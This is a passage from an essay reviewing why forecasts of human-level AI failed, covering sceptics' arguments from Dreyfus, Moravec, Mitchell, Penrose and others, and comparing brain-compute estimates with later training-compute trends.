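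Etzioni also objected to Kurzweil's claim that computers could read 100 million sentences, arguing that they only retrieved words. "Don't mistake a clear view for a short distance," he added. George Montañez, a computer scientist at Harvey Mudd College, pointed out that AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, had not taught itself everything, because people had defined what counted as winning. He was right, but his objection is about who deserves credit for the result. A system that needs people to set its goals could still do all human intellectual work.

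Robert J. Marks, the director of the Discovery Institute's centre, made the most sweeping claim when he predicted that the singularity would be remembered like the homunculus, the artificial man alchemists hoped to create. He argued that no algorithm appears able to produce consciousness, so no computer can have it. His argument resembles Penrose's and depends on an assumption about consciousness that most AI researchers reject.

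Two months later, in Montreal, Marcus debated Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Both thought the systems of 2019 coped badly with situations unlike those in their training data, and neither thought making the same networks bigger would be enough. They disagreed about the remedy. Marcus wanted hybrid systems that combined neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. Bengio thought neural networks could learn to reason deliberately with new designs and training methods, without a traditional rule-based system.

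OpenAI's GPT-3, which appeared six months later, was mainly a larger version of an earlier model. It could do many new tasks from a few examples, which surprised people on both sides of the argument. Since then, companies have trained networks to reason in steps before answering, much as Bengio hoped. They have also connected them to programming tools and proof checkers such as Lean, which brings them closer to Marcus's hybrids.

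### The reasons panelists gave

The table counts people, so someone who repeated a reason in several years appears once in that row. It also includes Selman's explanation, which he gave after the AAAI panel ended. The same few people took part repeatedly. Brooks moderated in 2006, gave a talk in 2007 and wrote answers in 2008 and 2017, and Kurzweil was the target on most of these occasions. A high count therefore shows that a reason was popular among the people organisers liked to invite.

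| Reason for delay or doubt | Who gave it | People | Later events that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster computers are not enough without better methods | Gelernter, Brooks, Pinker, Bostrom, Marcus, Bengio | 6 | Old neural-network ideas worked once computers were fast enough, but language models also needed a new design |
| Growth is not accelerating everywhere, or will level off | Norvig, Hawkins, Nordmann, Walton, Etzioni | 5 | GDP has not accelerated, while AI test scores have risen faster than many forecasters expected |
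| Machines cannot see the world or handle objects | Brooks, Moore, Koch, Tononi, Selman | 5 | Machines now describe pictures well, but household robots remain unreliable |
| Machines handle words without understanding or common sense | Gelernter, Marcus, Etzioni, Selman | 4 | GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025; whether it understands is disputed |
| The mind or brain is more complex than enthusiasts think | Hofstadter, Horgan, Puri | 3 | Nobody has copied a human brain, but recent progress did not require it |
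| People believe in the singularity because they want to | Zorpette, Horgan, Wilson | 3 | Forecasters' ages are practically unrelated to how soon they expect AI |
| Software cannot be conscious | Gelernter, Marks | 2 | None, because no agreed test exists |
| Exponential progress looks slow until near the end | Kurzweil | 1 | AI improved much faster after 2012, but his forecast for brain simulation failed |
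| People may not be clever enough to build it | Brooks | 1 | Training has produced abilities that nobody designed in detail |
| People still have to supply the goals and the data | Montañez | 1 | Systems now do long tasks alone, but people still choose what they train for |

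## Arguments that intelligence is harder to build than predicted

Most panelists gave their reasons for doubt in a sentence or two, but philosophers and computer scientists have developed several of the same reasons into full arguments. These are easier to test because readers can check each premise against what later machines could do.

Some arguments imply only that strong AI would come late, because researchers underestimated the problem. Others imply that it will never come, at least on a digital computer. Decades of delay fit both claims equally well, but a late success fits only the first, because it shows that the task was hard but possible.

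### Dreyfus on rules and relevance

Many AI researchers of the 1960s assumed that thinking means applying rules to explicit facts, and that programmers could write down both. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, tried to show that they could not. One of his examples was a program that bets on horse races using each horse's age, jockey and past results. Dreyfus granted that it might do better than the average handicapper, but facts such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a jockey's recent fight with the owner sometimes decide the race.

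His general argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A digital computer can use a fact only if someone has stated it explicitly and without ambiguity.
2. In everyday life, there is no end to the facts that might turn out to matter.
3. A program that checks all of them never finishes. A program that leaves some out will sometimes leave out the one that matters.
4. A rule for picking out the relevant facts does not help, because the program then needs another rule for deciding when to apply it, and so on without end.
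5. People manage without such rules, because they keep countless facts at the edge of their attention and notice the right one when it matters.
6. So a digital computer cannot match people in everyday situations.

Language is a further difficulty because the meaning of a word depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings are just as open. People leave all these meanings a little vague and settle them only as far as they need to. A program that had to fix the meaning of every other word before it could fix the meaning of any one could never start.

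Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and judged how far digital computers could get in each.

| Area | His examples | His forecast | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association without meaning | Memorising nonsense syllables, translating word by word | Computers can do it | Correct |
| Simple formal problems | Nim, draughts, reading a typed page | Computers can do it | Correct |
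| Complex formal problems | Chess, Go, difficult theorems | Only to a small extent | Wrong. Machines beat the best players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016 and 2017, and have proved famous conjectures. |
| Everyday activities | Riddles, translating ordinary language, recognising distorted patterns | Digital computers cannot do it | Wrong for all three examples |

The forecast for everyday activities held for about fifty years. It failed because neural networks can learn without anyone stating the facts. A neural network runs on a digital computer and follows exact rules, but those rules only cover how to adjust the strengths of its connections after each example. Nobody has to specify which features of a photograph matter.

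Dreyfus quoted Claude Shannon, who had imagined a computer that would work naturally with patterns and vague similarities, but Dreyfus did not realise that a digital computer could simulate such a machine.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), ridiculing a claim from the previous year that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 table-tennis matches against people, beating every beginner and losing to every advanced player. Papert was right about the arm, but building a fast arm does not solve the problem of how a program can decide which facts about a horse are relevant.

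### What Dreyfus overlooked about chess

Dreyfus reported that a chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)* (Martin and Williams, 2025) identifies this report as the source of the popular story that he declared no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. He accepted that a computer could in principle solve any problem with explicit data and rules, including chess. But he also listed chess as "uncomputable", and Martin and Williams reconstruct his reasons for thinking it could not be solved in practice.

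Tracing every possible chess game to its end would take a computer far too long, and nobody has found a mathematical shortcut for chess like the one for nim. In nim, two players take turns removing matches from one of several rows, and whoever takes the last match wins. If the number of matches in each row is written in binary, a player who leaves an even number of ones in every column after each turn is certain to win. For example, rows of 3, 4 and 5 matches are 011, 100 and 101 in binary, and the middle column has an odd number of ones. Taking two matches from the row of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101, so every column has an even number.

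Dreyfus thought the remaining option was to write rules of thumb that pick out promising moves. He believed these would never capture what an expert sees on the board, because part of being an expert is knowing when to break the rules.

IBM's Deep Blue searched through possible moves and used rules of thumb, but it also had records of 700,000 grandmaster games. When it reached a position from one of those games, it gave extra weight to moves that strong players had won with. Sometimes it played such a move without searching.

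Dreyfus may have been right that experts cannot state their skill as rules, but he was wrong to infer that a computer could not acquire it. Grandmasters had never explained their judgement, but a machine could still use it because their games recorded the results. Language models learn similarly from much of what people have written.

### Neural networks and the critique

Dreyfus returned to the subject in 1988, when neural networks were coming back into fashion. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he wrote with his brother Stuart, an engineer, describes two research programmes that began in the 1950s. Newell and Simon wanted computers to manipulate symbols that stood for facts. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, built a network called the perceptron that learned from examples to tell patterns apart.

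By 1970 Rosenblatt's neural-network approach had almost no funding. Minsky and Papert had published a book in 1969 proving that single-layer networks could not do certain simple tasks, and most researchers thought the result applied to all networks. The Dreyfus brothers thought researchers had accepted this conclusion so readily because Western philosophers had long assumed that understanding something means having a theory of it.

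The field spent about fifteen years mostly on a method that did not lead to strong AI, which could explain part of the delay. But the computers of 1970 were far too slow to train large networks, so more money for Rosenblatt would probably have saved much less than fifteen years.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus wrote that the success of neural networks might show that people behave intelligently without a theory of the world in their heads. That would confirm Hubert's view of human thinking. But the brothers doubted that networks would learn common sense, because any set of examples can be generalised in more than one way, and a network might not generalise as people do.

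Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued that, to generalise as people do, a neural network might need human desires and emotions, and a body that can get hurt. The same examples can be generalised in more than one way. In the sequence 2, 4, 8, doubling each number gives 16 next, while adding 2, then 4, then 6 gives 14. Both answers are valid, but most people find one more natural. A designer can build that preference into a network for one kind of problem, but it will not ensure reasonable answers to other kinds.

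Language models have none of these, as far as anyone can tell, yet they usually continue a story or an argument in ways people find sensible. They seem to have learned much of our sense of what is reasonable from human writing. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière, 2024) likewise argues that the models' success challenges several long-held assumptions about neural networks.

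Neural networks sometimes generalise in ways no person would. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes changes to a picture that people cannot see but that make a program mislabel it. It also describes "shortcut learning", in which a network learns an accidental pattern in its training examples that gives the right answers there and wrong ones elsewhere. Giving a program a body might not fix either problem, but both show that getting the right answers on familiar examples is not enough.

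Some followers of Dreyfus no longer dispute what the machines can do. Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, accepts that deep learning succeeds as engineering but argues that it does not address the deeper problem. On this view, a network can calculate that one reading of a situation is 60 per cent likely and another 40 per cent, but it cannot see that the situation calls for commitment instead of calculation, because nothing matters to it.

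If Shakeri means that machines do not experience anything as mattering to them, the claim is like Searle's and cannot explain why machines' abilities have developed more slowly than predicted. If the claim is about behaviour, it is doubtful, because chatbots often tell people that a choice has no best answer or that their question is the wrong one.

Neural networks therefore support Dreyfus's explanation of why rule-based AI failed, and contradict his forecast for digital computers.

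### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus also argued that researchers kept predicting success too soon because of the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who worked on machine translation. The fallacy is the belief that AI research has been moving along a continuous path towards human intelligence since the first programs, so that any improvement counts as progress. As Mitchell recounts, Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

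Machine translation was an early example of a problem that proved harder than predicted. Researchers had a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five American government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on translation over the next ten years. Many people expected a working system soon. Bar-Hillel pointed out that researchers had solved many problems, but only the easiest ones, and that the few remaining were very hard.

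The fallacy helps explain Simon's prediction that machines would do any work a man can do. The programs he had seen could solve logic problems and puzzles, and he expected the same methods to work for everything else. Mitchell quotes the prediction from a 1960 book rather than a 1965 one, which would make Simon's deadline 1980 instead of 1985.

But some first steps do lead to more general systems. Mitchell gives Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, and GPT-3 as examples of systems that people described as steps towards general AI. Deep Blue and Watson had few important successors. GPT-3's successors kept its basic design and became far more general, although companies also added new kinds of training.

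Dreyfus's warning that early successes may not lead to general intelligence gave no way to judge in 2020 whether GPT-3 was another such case. A better test was whether the same method kept working on harder and more varied tasks without engineers rebuilding it for each one. Deep Blue would have failed this test because it could play chess but not draughts.

### Common sense and Cyc

In 1960, Bar-Hillel gave an example of why translation was so hard. A boy called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Someone translating this into German has to decide whether "pen" means a writing pen (*Stift*) or a playpen (*Laufstall*).

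Bar-Hillel thought a translation program would need a universal encyclopaedia, and that expecting one was absurd. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen", in a story about a boy called John who is looking for his toy box. People take "pen" to mean a playpen without noticing the other meaning, because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen, that nothing fits inside something smaller than itself, and that families with toy boxes often have playpens. A program needs the same knowledge, and it also needs to know the exceptions. If John had been looking for a drawing of a box, for example, it might well have been drawn in pen.

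According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, Minsky was more hopeful and thought common sense might be a matter of cataloguing a few hundred thousand facts. He soon became less optimistic, and by 1982 he was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

The largest attempt to write the catalogue was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in Texas in 1984. Using a logical language, his staff entered everyday facts by hand, such as that people stay dead once they die. Lenat hoped that after about ten years Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules.

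By 2017 Cyc held about 24 million rules and facts, nearly a hundred times Douglas Lenat's estimate, and had taken more than 1,000 person-years of work. Companies used it for some specialised jobs, but it never learned to read well enough to take over from the staff who wrote its rules.

The Dreyfus brothers explained this kind of failure by suggesting that common sense might be a skill, with no underlying theory to write down. A child who plays with water and sand every day for several years learns what they usually do and how to handle them, without learning any physics. Cyc's failure fits this explanation but does not prove it, because a defender can always say that the list was still too short.

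Language models acquired much of the same knowledge without being given a list. They have no difficulty with the example of John's playpen. In HellaSwag, a test published in 2019, a system must pick the most sensible continuation of a description of an everyday event. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 95 per cent on it in 2023, roughly the same as people. Mitchell had written in 2021 that no one knew how to capture such knowledge in machines.

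A high score on a test of common sense does not show that a system has common sense in general, because shortcuts can raise scores and written questions do not test the common sense people use when handling objects. Still, although the lack of common sense is a good explanation for why predictions with deadlines before about 2020 failed, it is a much weaker reason to expect a long delay now.

### Moravec's paradox

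Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes a hundred small multiplications and many additions, and most people will make a mistake somewhere. A phone does it in less than a millionth of a second. A four-year-old can take one sock out of a full laundry basket while talking about something else, but this is hard for a robot. It has to find the edge of the sock, which has no fixed shape, among other cloth of the same colour. It then has to pull hard enough to free the sock without pulling out half the laundry too.

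Hans Moravec wrote in 1988, as quoted by Mitchell, that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He attributed the difference to evolution, which has been improving animals' senses and movement for about a billion years, while abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People find seeing and grasping easy because they don't notice the work their brains are doing.

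Early researchers often ignored that hidden work. Simon thought everything interesting in cognition took longer than a tenth of a second, about the time it takes to recognise one's mother. This left out most of perception, which makes it easier to understand why he predicted that machines would do "any work a man can do". *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a workshop report by Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), found that Moravec's asymmetry had been surprisingly resilient despite considerable progress.

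The pattern has since become less tidy.

| Task | Difficulty for people | What machines could do by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply ten-digit numbers | Slow and error-prone | Solved since the 1940s |
| Prove a famous conjecture | Almost nobody can | Have proved several |
| Hold a conversation | Easy | Passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025 |
| Describe a photograph | Easy | Good with most ordinary scenes |
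| Drive across a city | Easy after practice | Waymo was giving 250,000 paid rides a week by April 2025 |
| Tidy an unfamiliar kitchen | Easy | Possible in demonstrations, but unreliable |

In April 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence showed a two-armed wheeled robot cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to it, though it did not always succeed. The household robot that 1X began selling later that year still needed remote human operators for unfamiliar chores. Most adults find both fluent conversation and reliable housework easy, so how easy a task is for people does not by itself explain why machines got so much better at conversation first.

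The supply of training data probably explains more. People have written trillions of words online, but nobody has recorded the forces in their fingers during billions of household chores. Driving is an intermediate case because cars can record data as they drive. If this is right, household robots should improve as companies gather more data, and Moravec's paradox is a reason for delay rather than a permanent barrier.

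Moravec's paradox can also explain predictions that were too pessimistic. The researchers who expected HLMI to arrive before a machine solved a Millennium-level problem seem to have assumed that the problems hardest for people would also be hardest for machines. The paradox implies that machines would be able to do advanced mathematics well before housework.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell blames overconfident predictions on four fallacies, including treating narrow progress as a step towards general intelligence and misjudging which tasks are easy. Both apply to her opening example, the promises of driverless cars for 2020, which included Elon Musk's statement in 2019 that there would be over a million within a year. Driving on a clear motorway was narrow progress, and most of what remained involved quick judgements about other people, which human drivers make without thinking.

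A third source of error is the use of words such as "understand" for what programs do. The computer scientist Drew McDermott called such words "wishful mnemonics" in 1976. A programmer who names the main part of a program UNDERSTAND may persuade himself that it understands. McDermott suggested naming it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it understood something.

Tests can have misleading names too. Programs beat people on tests named for "reading comprehension" or "language understanding", and journalists reported that computers now read better than humans. Mitchell objected that the tests covered only a narrow part of those abilities. Misleading names explain such headlines better than they explain predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Legg based his date mostly on hardware trends and expected advances in algorithms, so different names for the programs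 would not have changed it.

Dismissive names can also mislead. Someone who thinks of language models as "autocomplete" has little reason to expect that one could help prove the Riemann hypothesis.

The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell cites evidence from psychology and neuroscience that people's abstract ideas depend on their bodies, senses and emotions. She criticises forecasters who estimate the brain's computing power and assume that a machine with as much power would need only the right software. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, suggested that networks would need a few orders of magnitude more connections to understand documents at a human level, and that "the hardware people will fix that".

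Hinton was closer to the truth about documents. Much larger networks without bodies can now summarise a contract or find the flaw in an argument, though people still dispute whether they understand what they read. Human intelligence may depend on a body even if some other kinds of intelligence do not. The fallacy that intelligence is all in the brain better explains failed predictions about physical work, where a machine has to act and observe the results.

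Millhouse and colleagues report that Mitchell added a fifth fallacy in her talk at the 2021 workshop, the belief that intelligence can exist in a pure form without the goals and biases of a particular creature. This belief is hard to test because language models learned from people and may have absorbed their biases.

All of these fallacies lead to predictions that are too early, except misjudging what is easy, which can make predictions too early or too late. None of them explains the sceptics' own mistakes, such as those Lighthill and Dreyfus made about methods nobody had yet tried.

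### Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that no computer could equal the human mind depends on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made the argument in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose made it famous in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).

1. A computer that proves theorems works within some formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. Call it F, and suppose that it covers basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite.
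2. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G, which amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence".
3. F cannot prove G. If it could, it could also check that proof and so prove that G is provable, which is the opposite of what G says. F would then be inconsistent.
4. So G is true, and a human mathematician can see that it is.
5. The mathematician therefore knows something that the computer cannot prove. The same goes for any other computer, so no computer is equal to the human mind.

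The argument's weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. The reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent, and nobody could be sure of that for a program complicated enough to match a whole human mind.

Armstrong and colleagues identify another hidden assumption, that a real program reasons perfectly and instantly knows everything that follows from its axioms. Real programs make mistakes and can contradict themselves, just as people do. People also have blind spots, which the philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can see that it is true and say so, but this does not make them more intelligent than Lucas.

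It is also unclear what the argument predicts. Armstrong and colleagues suggest a weaker, testable version, in which advanced AI will have trouble with self-reference. Nothing in the recent record suggests that such trouble is holding AI systems back.

The 2026 Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs make it much harder to believe that great mathematics requires something no computer can do, because mathematicians had failed to find either proof and machines did most of the work. The proofs do not directly refute Lucas and Penrose, since they are written in Lean and so lie within a formal system to which Gödel's theorem still applies.

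In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* (Bishop), the computer scientist Mark Bishop based a broader forecast on the Gödel argument, Searle's argument and one of his own about consciousness. He argued that if running a program were enough to create consciousness, a cup of tea would be conscious too, because its physical states can be matched to the program's steps. Like Searle's, this argument puts no limit on what a machine can do.

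But Bishop also predicted a "humanity gap", in which a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than the AI alone. Chess is probably already a counterexample, since even a grandmaster's advice rarely improves the strongest programs' play. The evidence from mathematics is mixed. Levent Alpöge had to guide Claude to the right approach to the Riemann hypothesis, while OpenAI's system found its Navier–Stokes proof after people had set the problem.

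### Complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith gave a different argument in their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. It goes roughly like this:

1. To build a machine with human-level intelligence, engineers would need an adequate mathematical model of the system that produces human intelligence.
2. That system, the brain and body in their surroundings, is complex in a strict sense. It keeps changing, it has no fixed boundary, and its behaviour depends on its history and context.
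3. Nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of a system like that.
4. A computer can run only mathematical models, so no computer will have human-level intelligence.

Engineers may not need an exact model of the brain, even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can make one. People hold conversations without being able to model one another's brains. Inexact models can also be useful. The weather is a complex system, and forecasts for the next few days are usually good even though nobody can predict the weather on a particular day next year.

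The book's forecasts about language have done badly. Landgrebe and Smith devoted a chapter to arguing that machines would not master human language, because conversations are too open-ended to model. ChatGPT appeared a few months later. A defender could require a chatbot to build a relationship with someone over several years before it counts as having mastered language, which is a much higher standard than holding an ordinary conversation.

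Another mathematical argument comes from Bruce Edmonds, a specialist in computer simulation, who showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible circumstance. This rules out very little, because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, a machine could still outperform every person in every situation a person will ever face.

### Learning from experience after training

Many recent sceptics accept that computers can reason and converse but say they lack something else, often continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. A new employee who is told that a client hates phone calls will still know it months later. A language model can use the same information while it remains in the model's input, but the model's connection strengths normally stay fixed after release, so the information is lost by the next conversation unless other software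 saved it.

Notes work well for simple facts, but less well for the feel for a client that a good employee develops over fifty meetings and could not put into words. A system with ten thousand notes also has to identify which one matters now. This is the problem Dreyfus raised with his racehorse example, although language models judge relevance much better than the programs he was criticising.

Neural networks tend to lose old knowledge as they gain new knowledge, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This complicates the obvious solution of continuing to train the model. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, but it quickly forgot how when they taught it to add two.

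Forgetting remains a problem for much larger networks. In 2025 a team at MIT had a language model write notes on new passages and then trained it on those notes. Its score on questions about the passages, answered without seeing the text, rose from 33.5 to 47 per cent. But as the model was trained on more passages, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

In 2025, *A Definition of AGI*, which scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, gave GPT-5 zero for storing new long-term memories. That September, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, argued that language models do not learn from the consequences of their actions, and that systems which do will replace them.

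The best evidence that this matters less than Sutton thinks comes from mathematics in 2026. Claude took Alpöge's approach to the Riemann hypothesis further than Alpöge could, so a model can learn a good deal within a single project. Companies also release new models often, and could train each one on the experience of earlier models. Models would then learn from one version to the next, which is slower than the way a person learns but could draw on the work of millions of copies.

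AI's successes in 2026 were mostly on tasks that take hours or days and have a clear result. People usually need months to become good at a new job, so these successes are weak evidence about whether a machine could become good at one too.

A more direct test would be to give a system an ordinary office job for six months without retraining it, and compare its work in the last month with its work in the first. A capable employee would improve a great deal in that time.

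## Arguments about computing power, software and money

Hans Moravec thought strong AI was late because computers had been too weak, a simpler explanation than any that Dreyfus or Penrose gave. In his view, researchers had spent decades trying to imitate the human mind on computers barely powerful enough to imitate an insect.

### Moravec's calculation

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that did roughly the same job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina took 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the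 retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS.

*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) equates 1,000 MIPS on the same scale with about the brainpower of a guppy, a small fish. A human is nearly 17 doublings above that. AI programs typically had about 500 MIPS in 1998, and this was doubling every year, so they would have had 1,000 in 1999. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for 1965, when AI researchers' computers ran at about 1 MIPS and the gap was nearly 27 doublings.

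| Doubling time | Human level, starting from 1,000 MIPS in 1999 | Human level, starting from 1 MIPS in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2016 | 1992 |
| 18 months | 2024 | 2005 |
| 24 months | 2032 | 2018 |

In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would match human workers within twenty years. Moravec estimated that this would take about 100 million MIPS of computing power. For AI researchers to have that much by 1985, computers would have had to double in power every nine months, but they were doubling about every two years. If Moravec's estimate is even roughly right, the predictions of the 1960s could not have come true on time, however good the programs were.

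Few researchers at the time thought that a lack of computing power was holding AI back. John McCarthy, who supervised Moravec at Stanford, believed that existing computers were powerful enough and that the field lacked theory. He joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec's hardware forecast was roughly right. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second, before 2030. By 2025, a graphics card costing about 1,000 dollars could do more than 100 trillion simple operations a second. The match is loose, because such a card is fast only at certain kinds of arithmetic. But nobody can buy a home computer that thinks as well as a person, so computing power on Moravec's scale was not enough by itself.

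### Objections to the brain comparison

Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, pointed out that if faster computers drive progress, funders could, oddly, speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Moravec answered with a model in which 1,000 researchers each cost 100,000 dollars a year, plus the same again for a computer, and the computers become powerful enough in year 20. If funders keep only ten researchers and spend the savings on hardware, those ten have enough power in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could get through all the necessary trial and error by then. He therefore thought computing power was in shorter supply than researchers but could not replace them.

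Hanson's other objection was harder to answer. Progress had followed computing power in fields such as chess and speech recognition. Many researchers had avoided those fields because they expected slow computers to hold them back, and had chosen problems where the obstacle seemed to be how much knowledge a program had. That distinction has since become less clear, because language models have a great deal of knowledge but acquired it by processing trillions of words, which nobody could have afforded to do on the computers of 1998.

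The retina is also a debatable yardstick. In the same set of replies, Anders Sandberg noted that it is highly optimised and nearly flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He suggested counting the signals that pass between groups of cortical cells instead. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second. Moravec's own figure rose a hundredfold over 25 years.

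| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | Compare switching in the brain and in circuits | 10¹² |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Scale up the retina by number of neurons | 10¹³ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Scale up the retina by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Count signals between groups of cells | 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | Count calculations at every connection | 2 × 10¹⁶ |

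The highest estimate of the brain's computing power is 20,000 times the lowest. That is a difference of about 14 doublings, which take 14 years at one a year or 21 years at one every 18 months. The choice of estimate can therefore move a forecast by two decades. No estimate in this range makes the predictions of the 1960s plausible, because even on the lowest, a 1-MIPS computer had a millionth of the power of a brain.

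Moravec's supporting evidence from chess is weaker. He calculated that Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. To explain why the match with Kasparov was nearly equal, he supposed that Kasparov could use his brain for chess at only one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a different guess would have fitted a different estimate of the brain's computing power equally well.

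### Training compute since 2012

Moravec's figure is for the computing power needed to run a mind, but modern AI systems also need a great deal of computing power for training. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the amount used to train notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, it grew by a factor of about 230 million between 2012 and 2025. Doubling every two years, the old pace of computer hardware, would have given a factor of about 90.

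Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the performance of AI chips at a given price has improved by 49 per cent a year since 2023, while the cost of training the leading models has risen 3.5-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows a little over fivefold a year, close to the growth Epoch AI measured for leading language models.

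Moravec had not expected this. In 1998 he contrasted the exponential growth of computer power with the "merely linear increases bought by money", and said he would rather work patiently towards AI around 2020 than campaign for a crash project. He did predict that commercial investment would eventually far exceed government programmes, but he expected it to go into robots.

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power also gives a rough figure for the computing involved in human learning. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain that does 10¹⁴ operations a second does about 10²³ by the age of thirty. In 2020, OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ to train GPT-3, the first language model that could pick up many new tasks from a few examples. The two figures are surprisingly close. But training compute for the leading language models has since grown by a factor of about 10,000, and people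 still dispute whether any of them is strong AI. Either the brain does far more computing than Moravec thought, or it learns much more from each operation.

### Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams

A shortage of hardware can't fully explain the delay, because the fastest supercomputer passed Moravec's 100 million MIPS in 2005 and nobody knew how to make it think. In his 2007 lecture *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge imagined that people would never learn to "do the software". He still thought a singularity was the most likely future, barring a catastrophe, but he wanted to plan for the alternative.

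In Vinge's scenario, programmers cannot make use of more powerful computers, and their largest projects collapse. Customers then stop paying for better chips, so manufacturers slow down and Moore's law fails even though physics would allow it to continue. Vinge called this period the "Age of Failed Dreams", and in his scenario elderly enthusiasts in care homes are still asking in 2040 where the singularity is.

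| Vinge's symptom | By late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Creating software remains a job for software engineers | Partly. Language models write much of the code at many companies, but engineers still direct and check it. |
| Projects that try to exploit better hardware fail more and more spectacularly | No. The projects that used the most computing power produced today's language models. |
| Some failures are so deep that the only option is to walk away | Yes, though this was nothing new. In 2012 the US Air Force abandoned a logistics system after spending about a billion dollars. |
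| Large, fully automatic systems fail spectacularly | Partly. A faulty security update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, but it was not a failure of full automation. |
| Demand for advanced hardware falls, and Moore's law fails with it | No. The total power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. |
| Research on materials for computing stagnates | No clear sign of it. |
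| Simple, regular hardware such as data storage is the last to stagnate | No. Hard disks have been getting cheaper more slowly since about 2010, while AI chips have kept improving. |
| People have huge databases but no software to exploit them | No. Engineers trained language models on them. |
| Strong AI remains unfulfilled, as do molecular assemblers | Disputed for strong AI. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. |

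In 2007 the start of this scenario looked plausible. Processors had stopped getting much faster around 2005, so manufacturers put several on each chip, but most programs could not divide their work among them. Training a neural network, however, consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which thousands of simple processors can do at once. Graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to suit this well.

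Vinge's explanation fits the years before 2012 better than the years since, when people found a way to use the hardware without writing the intelligent part of the program themselves. The later steps in his chain of events could still happen if AI companies cannot earn back what they spend on chips. Demand for chips could then fall before anyone builds strong AI, and better hardware would arrive more slowly.

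### Accelerating returns and the complexity brake

According to Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps people build the next. Progress with any one method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-shaped curve that levels off. Kurzweil argued that another method then takes over. Shrinking transistors, the trend known as Moore's law, was the fifth such method in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and in 2001 he expected it to end by 2019.

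He gave a short mathematical version. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and *V* the speed that a dollar buys. He assumed that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that faster computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed:

*V* = *aW* and d*W*/d*t* = *bV*, so d*W*/d*t* = *abW*

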